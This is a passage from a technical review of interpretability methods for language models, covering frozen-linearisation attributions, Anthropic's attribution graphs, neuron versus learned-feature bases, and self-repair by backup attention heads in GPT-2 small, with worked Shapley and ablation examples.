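| Attention weights frozen | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.942 |
| LayerNorm divisor frozen | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.947 |
| Both frozen | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.948 |

Freezing both gave the best score on all nine datasets in the study, and most of the gain came from freezing LayerNorm. The ranking can depend very little on the sum. In the digit model, the unrepaired credits had badly wrong totals but ranked the parts of the image almost as well as the repaired ones.

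### A whole language model as one linear map

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applies the same idea to recent language models. Many of them have no biases, so only normalisation, attention and the activation functions prevent an exact sum. Golden freezes the divisor in every normalisation and the weights in every attention head. The activation functions can also be partly frozen. Swish, for example, is x times sigmoid(x), where the sigmoid is a smooth curve from 0 to 1. Once the sigmoid is frozen at its current value, Swish multiplies x by a constant.

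With all of this frozen, the model's output vector is a sum with one term per input token:

$$y = \sum_i J_i\, x_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $J_i$ is a matrix that depends on the whole text. Golden calls these matrices the *detached Jacobian*. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, and "detached" refers to the instruction that blocks the gradient. The frozen model has constant returns, so Euler's theorem applies.

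Golden tested models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Mistral Ministral and OLMo 2 families. The largest was a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The spread of the reconstruction errors was about a millionth of the spread of the output values with 32-bit arithmetic, and about a thousandth with 16-bit. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output.

A few directions accounted for most of what each matrix did. Given the words "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The main output directions corresponded to plausible next words such as "most" and "one", and in some models to words about bridges and the area around the Golden Gate.

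"Locally linear" usually describes a function that is linear in some region around a point, as a bias-free ReLU network is. Golden's map is exact only at the input it was calculated for, because changing a word slightly would also change the frozen quantities.

Exactness at a single input is also easy to achieve, so it doesn't determine how to divide the credit. In Llama's feed-forward layers, each neuron multiplies two factors, a gate and a second signal. Suppose one word sets the gate to 2 and another sets the second signal to 3, so the neuron outputs 6. Golden freezes the gate, which gives all 6 to the second word. Freezing the second signal instead, and treating the gate like any other Swish function, would give all 6 to the first word. Both methods assign exactly 6 in total. The neuron outputs 0 if either word is removed, so the Shapley value gives each word 3.

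### Attribution graphs

A linear map from words to output gives no credit to the steps in between. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) wanted to credit those steps too. They studied two language models, a small one with 18 layers and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They first replace the feed-forward layers. They train a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to predict the outputs of all the feed-forward layers using units called *features*. Training keeps most features inactive on any given token. Each feature takes the running sum at one layer as its input and can add to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Many features are easy to describe, such as one that responds to the word "digital" or one that makes the model more likely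 to name a sport.

A *local replacement model*, built for a given text, uses the features in place of the neurons and freezes the attention weights and normalisation divisors at the values they had in the original model. An error term at each layer adds whatever the features fail to reproduce, so the outputs match the original model's exactly.

The only remaining nonlinear steps are the thresholds that decide whether each feature is active. If feature s has activity $a_s$ and its frozen connection to a later feature t has strength $w_{s \to t}$, the credit from s to t is $a_s w_{s \to t}$. All the credits into t, including those from embeddings and error terms, add up exactly to its input before the threshold. Suppose t receives 6 from one earlier feature, 3 from another and 1 from an error term. Its input is 10, but nobody can interpret the 1 from the error term or trace it further back.

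Drawing an arrow for every credit produces an *attribution graph*. The small model completes the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph for this text has three main paths, which run from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote each word's first letter.

A graph can have millions of arrows even for a short text, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the most influential features. To measure a feature's influence, they ignore the signs of the credits, scale each feature's incoming credits to sum to 1, and multiply along every path to the output. These influences don't add up the way the credits do. If a word acts on the output only through one feature, and nothing else affects the feature or the output, the word and the feature each have an influence of 1, for a total of 2. Adding credits from several layers of a network causes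 the same overcount.

### How much the features miss

The transcoder's reconstruction error, averaged over layers, was about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Haiku. These errors build up when the features run without correction. On texts where the small model was right but not very confident, it and the uncorrected replacement agreed on the most likely next token only half the time.

The share of a graph's influence that comes from error terms varies with the text. For example, when the small model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", 61% of the influence on this output comes from the words in the prompt and 39% from error terms. With a simpler transcoder, whose features each write to a single layer, only 37% comes from the words. When Haiku refuses a scrambled request for malware, almost everything active on the scrambled words is an error term, so the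 graph can't explain the refusal.

The sums are exact in all these cases. An error term would make them exact even if the features explained nothing, so the size of the error is more informative than whether the credits add up.

### Testing the graphs by intervention

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs' predictions by changing features inside the original model. In the graph for Haiku adding 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the answer and another works out its last digit. The researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, and Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if the last digits had been 9 and 9. Reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, rather than the 92 expected from 6 and 6.

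They reversed the features because setting them to zero often had too little effect. They suspect that each experiment captures only part of the mechanism. A credit of 6 in the graph therefore doesn't mean that ablating the feature would lower the real model's output by 6.

In a broader test on 20 texts, the researchers removed every feature in turn and measured the effect on later features. The graph's influence scores ranked these effects fairly well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.72. Part of this agreement was guaranteed, because the researchers also kept the attention weights frozen during the interventions, which nearly forces a feature's direct effect on another to match the graph. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether the graph correctly predicted how those direct effects spread to later features.

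In their third test, Ameisen and colleagues applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The mismatch grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the responses. They suspect that the frozen normalisation is responsible. With x = (3, 4), the frozen model predicts that removing the second part changes nothing, but the real output rises by 0.4. Later layers can also respond to a removal in other ways. For example, some attention heads start performing the function of a head that was removed.

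### What the frozen quantities leave out

The credits add up exactly for the frozen model, but none go to whatever set the frozen quantities. Sometimes this omits the most interesting part of the computation. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", probably using attention heads that look for an earlier "Aunt" and copy the word after it. The graph gives credit to the earlier "Sally" for supplying the information, but none to either "Aunt" for directing attention there.

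Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. They describe their graphs as "essentially useless" in many such cases.

They suggest dividing each match score among pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key. This is natural because the score is a sum of products, so each pair has its own term, much like the synergy of two contributors. But 200 active features on each side would make 40,000 pairs for every head and every pair of tokens. We would also need a rule for splitting each pair's term between its two features.

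### Neurons or learned features

A model's neurons, rather than learned features, could serve as the contributors. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the running sum. A feed-forward layer's output is therefore the sum of what its neurons add, plus any bias, with no error term.

Researchers turned to learned features because neurons seemed impossible to interpret. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. A neuron's credit would then belong to a mixture of unrelated concepts. In tests by Ameisen and colleagues, learned features were considerably easier to interpret than neurons, even when the tests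 ignored the neurons' weak activations.

Several studies in 2026 were more favourable to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons represent a model's computation as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders do, and traced circuits directly through the neurons. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata estimates that, counting positive and negative activations separately, about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs.

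In Cammarata's account, a neuron that seems to mix unrelated things has usually developed in small steps. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary. The percentages also depend on how strictly the auditor defines a single job and whether weak activations count. Some researchers are unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

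*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. It contributes "John" in both cases, so it is not the mixture of concepts that its activations alone suggest. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

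This finding is more relevant to dividing credit, because credit depends on what a neuron contributes to a particular output. A neuron with several uses can still have clear credit on each text, as long as it serves only one use at a time.

However, interpretable neurons don't close the Euler gap. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If the score only measures whether the answer is right, removing any one of those neurons leaves the score unchanged, so their marginal contributions are all zero.

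The number of contributors is another difficulty. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse and predictable units. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues kept the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need if their loss may rise by the same amount. Among Gemma 3 models, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons per token.

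In many models, the running sum grows quickly from layer to layer, so normalisation shrinks older contributions unless later layers repeat them. A graph of neurons can then contain a long chain that passes on the same information. A learned cross-layer feature can replace this chain because it writes to many layers at once. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model completing an analogy between Zagreb and Copenhagen. With features that each write to one layer, the graph has a path through seven successive Copenhagen features. With cross-layer features, all seven collapse into the first layer.

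The cross-layer graph is simpler but can be less faithful. It does not show the Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers, which was visible with the single-layer features.

Learned features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve texts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Larger transcoders produced more specialised features. Direct credits in a frozen graph are linear, so this kind of splitting doesn't distort the totals. A group of features gets the sum of its members' credits however finely the transcoder divides them. With Shapley values calculated by ablation, the group's total can change when its features are split, just as a data owner's payment can change when the owner splits into several companies.

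Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down completely into interpretable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that the team's priorities had shifted over the previous year, largely because current safety work needs interpretability. The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explained.

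## Attention heads that back each other up

An attribution graph with frozen attention and normalisation can't show how later parts of a model respond when an earlier part is removed. In a normal run, this response can hide most of the effect of the removal. The best-documented case is GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how it finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

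The right answer is "Mary". The model's score is its *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. A score of zero means the model gives the two names equal probability. Across 100,000 such sentences, the average score was 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

### Name movers and backups

Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 heads. One group detects that "John" has occurred twice. A second group uses that information to steer later heads away from "John". Three *name-mover heads* then attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Two *negative name movers* also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit, which may limit the penalty for confident mistakes.

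Ablating all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%, or about 0.18. Other heads raised the logit of "Mary" instead. Wang and colleagues named the eight with the largest influence *backup name movers*. In the intact model, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, while the others attended equally to both names or mainly to "John".

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the same heads one at a time and together by setting them to zero. They used different prompts, with an average logit difference of 2.57.

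| Heads removed | Sum of the losses, one head at a time | Loss when all go together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The total to divide among the eleven heads is 1.30, since the other 1.27 of the logit difference remains without them. Their marginal contributions sum to 0.67, so the Euler gap is −0.63 and almost half of the total goes uncredited. Testing only the three name movers would not have revealed this, because with the backups in place, the losses from removing each name mover nearly add up to the loss from removing all three.

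These figures give Shapley values if each group counts as one contributor. The name movers alone are worth 1.00, which is 1.30 minus the 0.30 lost without the backups. By the same reasoning, the backups alone are worth 1.02. The name movers add 1.00 if they are added first and 0.28 if they are added second, so their Shapley value is the average, 0.64. The backups get 0.66, slightly more than half of the total. Treating the eleven heads as separate contributors could divide the 1.30 differently.

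Feed-forward layers show a similar pattern. The model still did well when Wang and colleagues ablated any one of them except the first, but it could not do the task when they ablated all the layers after the first.

### Direct effect and total effect

A head's *direct effect* is what its own output adds to the logit difference while everything else stays the same. Its *total effect* is the change in the logit difference when we remove the head and let later components respond. *Self-repair* is the difference between these two effects. The marginal contribution measures the total effect.

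Suppose one head adds 2 to the logit difference, and a later head adds nothing while the first is present but adds 1.5 if the first is removed. The first head's direct effect is 2, but removing it lowers the logit difference only from 2 to 1.5. Its total effect is therefore 0.5, and self-repair makes up the other 1.5.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, describe a second mechanism that needs no backup, in which a later part partly cancels what an earlier one wrote. If a head adds 2 and a later neuron subtracts 70% of that, the output is 0.6. Removing the head also removes the cancellation, so the output falls by 0.6 instead of 2, and the self-repair is the difference, 1.4.

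| | Direct effect | Loss from removal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head with a backup | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Its backup | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Head with a cancelling neuron | 2 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| The cancelling neuron | −1.4 | −1.4 | −0.7 |

In both pairs, the Euler gap equals the negative of the self-repair. Suppose the first part writes a, and the second writes b when the first is present and b′ when it is absent. Together they produce a + b, the first alone produces a, and the second alone produces b′. The gap is (a + b) − a − b′ = b − b′, and the self-repair is b′ − b.

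The direct effects do add up to the output, apart from the complications of normalisation. But they assign no credit to heads that act only through other heads, such as those that steer the name movers away from "John".

Gong and colleagues measured the direct effects in GPT-2 small before and after removing the name movers.

| Heads | Direct effect before | Direct effect after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
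| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The name movers' direct effect was 2.52, but removing them caused a net loss of only 0.28, so self-repair made up for 89% of that effect. Gong and colleagues attribute the compensation to the eight backups, but by their own figures the backups supply only about half of it (1.11 of 2.24). Most of the rest comes from the other 133 heads. The negative name movers probably account for some of it. In the 2022 experiments, they lowered the correct name's logit by less after the name movers were removed, and one began to raise it.

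### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues later found self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). So dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, although it could have contributed in GPT-2.

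One experiment gave a 32-layer model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the resulting drop in the logit of the model's top answer. Sometimes another attention layer increased its effect. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less. The feed-forward layers accounted for more of the compensation when the replaced layer was deeper, and for almost all of it when layer 23 was replaced.

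Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect in ordinary text and ablated single heads instead of whole layers. They found self-repair in several model families, but its size varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

Some of this repair needs no response from any head or neuron. Removing a head usually shortens the final running sum, so normalisation magnifies everything that remains. If the old divisor is r times the new one, the logit changes by

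$$(r-1)\times\text{old logit} \;-\; r\times\text{direct effect}.$$

If the old logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and r = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, after limiting the figure for each token to between 0 and 100%. They also describe this as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair restores 0.3, then 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, which is 50% of the self-repair.

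They traced another part of the repair to small sets of cancelling neurons. When they ablated one head in Llama-7B, the most important of the 11,008 neurons in the last feed-forward layer restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

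Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a simpler explanation than this variety suggests. They tested how four models with seven to nine billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. They changed these neurons' signal in steps, from its normal value (1) through a neutral value (0) to the value for the opposite statement (−1). At each step, they measured how much 81 later units, mostly neurons, contributed to the verdict.

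For 68 of the 81, the contribution changed roughly linearly, and for 52 of these it moved against the signal. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the later units were already opposing the signal in the intact model, so an ablation only removes that opposition. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten later heads they tested followed the same pattern. A negative name mover responded most strongly by far.

However, a straight line doesn't rule out backups. A unit that contributes 1 − λ, where λ is the strength of the signal, adds nothing in the intact model and 1 when the signal is neutral, as a dormant backup would. The evidence counts against a backup that stays off until the signal falls below some threshold, but the experiments cover only one type of question in the larger models, and the line holds only between the signal's normal and opposite values.

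*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both mechanisms in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one, the backup response grew and the suppression by other heads fell almost to zero.

These studies disagree about how much normalisation matters. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the response. The difference may come from the intervention, since replacing a neuron's value with its value from the opposite statement doesn't necessarily shorten the running sum. When Gong and colleagues held the divisors fixed in GPT-2 small, the backups kept about 80% of the growth in their effects.

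### Zero, average or another prompt

The choice of baseline affects both the marginal contributions and the total. Suppose two parts produce signals of 3 and 2, and the output is their product, 6. The table compares three baselines.

| Baseline values | Loss without the first | Loss without the second | Total to divide | Euler gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero: 0 and 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average: 2 and 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
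| Another prompt: 1 and 3 | 4 | −3 | 3 | −2 |

The model and the prompt are the same in every row, but the gap is positive, zero or negative depending on the baseline.

Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names, such as one in which Alice and Bob go to the store and Carol gives somebody a drink. They did not use zero because it is arbitrary and later parts of the model may rely on the head's usual output. Averages from the original sentences would have kept information that is the same in all of them, such as the fact that one name occurs twice, so a head that supplied only this information would have received no credit.

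Replacing a head's output with its output on a different, randomly chosen prompt keeps each value realistic, but the result depends on which prompt is chosen, so researchers have to average over many. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternatives for each original prompt.

Setting a head's output to zero can also distort normalisation. Rushing and Nanda found that doing this to one head of Pythia-160M sometimes raised the right answer's logit, even though the head's direct effect was positive. No later head or neuron could have responded, so the increase came entirely from normalisation dividing by a smaller number.

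Ahmad and colleagues put the baselines on a common scale. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for a true statement and 3 for the matching false one. Setting it to 4 removes the information about truth. Setting it to 0 puts it four times as far below 4 as the false statement does, which inverts the signal instead of removing it. Averages can also overshoot on individual prompts. For one name mover in GPT-2 small, the average fell outside the two natural values on 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for another name mover.

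### Scores from many ablations

Removing heads one at a time measures each head's value only while its backups are in place. Neuron Shapley, proposed by Ghorbani and Zou in 2020, instead measures what a neuron adds to many different sets of other neurons, most of which leave out a large part of the network. Rushing and Nanda warn that ablations can create internal states that no real input would produce. The Shapley value gives most of its weight to such states.

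An exact calculation would require about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations for all 144 heads, but only 2,048 for the eleven name movers and backups. Gong and colleagues ablated all 144 heads in turn on 48 prompts in 2.9 seconds. At that speed, the 2,048 combinations would take about 41 seconds, and sampling 1,000 random orders of all 144 heads would take about 50 minutes. Sampling 1,000 orders of GPT-2 small's 36,864 feed-forward neurons would take nearly nine days, unless the researcher stopped each order early.

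In 2024, Shah and colleagues proposed COAR, a regression method that Zhang and colleagues class with datamodels. The researcher ablates random sets of parts, rather than training networks on random subsets of data, and fits a linear formula that predicts the output based on which parts are present. Each part's coefficient is its credit. Ordinary regression on 144 heads requires at least 145 different runs, and more if the formula fits poorly.

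The credits depend on how many parts are absent in a typical run. If each part is absent independently with probability q, a part's coefficient approaches its average effect over those runs. For the name movers as a group, this average is (1 − q) × 0.28 + q × 1.00.

| Chance that each group is absent | Credit to name movers | Credit to backups | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0% | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
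| 10% | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.66 | 1.30 |
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1.88 |

At 50% ablation, the coefficients are the Banzhaf values, which equal the Shapley values when there are only two contributors. Light ablation gives coefficients close to the leave-one-out scores, so it hides the backups again.

A third option is to report the interaction as well as the separate values. The name movers are worth 1.00 alone, the backups are worth 1.02 alone, and their synergy is −0.72. These three numbers give the value of every combination of the two groups, which two credits can't do. This is harder for individual heads because there are so many interactions. 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and larger sets add more.

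Gong and colleagues reduce the work by measuring each head's interactions with only one set, the name movers. They ablate each remaining head with and without the name movers present, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows when the name movers are removed. They prove that this change in a head's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed set, including those that involve several name movers at once. The calculation took 5.7 seconds. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when they ranked heads by single ablations in the intact model.

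The researcher must already know which heads are the name movers, and the method gives only the sum of the interactions. The evidence from other tasks is weaker. In 12 tests on GPT-2 small, the scores correlated positively with measured repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. On eight other models, removing the main heads for repeating earlier text did more damage when the ten heads selected by the method were also removed than when ten random heads were. But a gradient method that used only the intact model did slightly better on average across model families.

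Another way to shrink a model is to recalculate the scores after every removal. *SInGE* (Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues, 2022) does this for neurons in image classifiers. It scores each neuron by adding up the size of the gradients as the neuron's weights shrink towards zero, removes the lowest-scoring neuron, and scores the rest again. With 85% of its weights removed and no retraining, one network had an accuracy of 92.8%, compared with 93.5% before pruning. Ranking neurons by their gradients at their original weights gave 28.3%. Only one neuron shrinks at a time, so the score is closer to a marginal contribution than to the Aumann–Shapley value. But because the scores are recalculated, a backup neuron's score can rise after the neuron it backs up is removed.

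### Credit for a head that does nothing

Suppose one head adds 1 to the output, and a second head, a perfect backup, would add 1 if the first were missing. Either head alone is enough, as with two datasets that each contain everything a model needs.

| | Active head | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The marginal contribution gives no credit to the idle backup, as some people might want, but it gives none to the active head either. The two heads are interchangeable in the value function, so crediting only the active head requires knowing what each head wrote, which the direct effect measures.

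McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility lies with the layer that acts in the intact model or with the parts that compensate for its loss. They suggest that theories of actual causation, which ask what caused a particular event, may help. It seems right to leave out a head that wrote nothing when explaining why GPT-2 produced "Mary" on one occasion. A head's marginal contribution is of practical use because it shows what would happen to the current model if somebody removed only that head.

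The Shapley value measures how much the head adds on average when any of the others might be missing, which is useful for judging how robust a behaviour is. The Shapley value also distinguishes the backup from a useless head, which would score zero in every row of the table. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a head's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can always make this distinction.

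Wang and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tested their circuit. A smaller circuit without the backups or the negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit missed by 0.46. The backups were therefore not needed to reproduce the intact model's behaviour. The researchers justified including them by showing that each head mattered once some other heads had been removed. That effect is also a marginal contribution, but it is measured in a damaged model that the researchers chose.

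In real models, backup heads are usually active even before other heads are ablated. The eight in GPT-2 small had a combined direct effect of 0.57 before any ablation. Removing one of them caused an average drop of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.10 once all three name movers were gone. Rushing and Nanda report that some of these heads also move names on other kinds of text without any ablation.

Someone trying to disable a behaviour needs to know the effect of removing a group of heads together, which the heads' individual credits don't show. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 11%. Removing the eight backups as well lowered it by about half, and the model still chose the right name 71% of the time.
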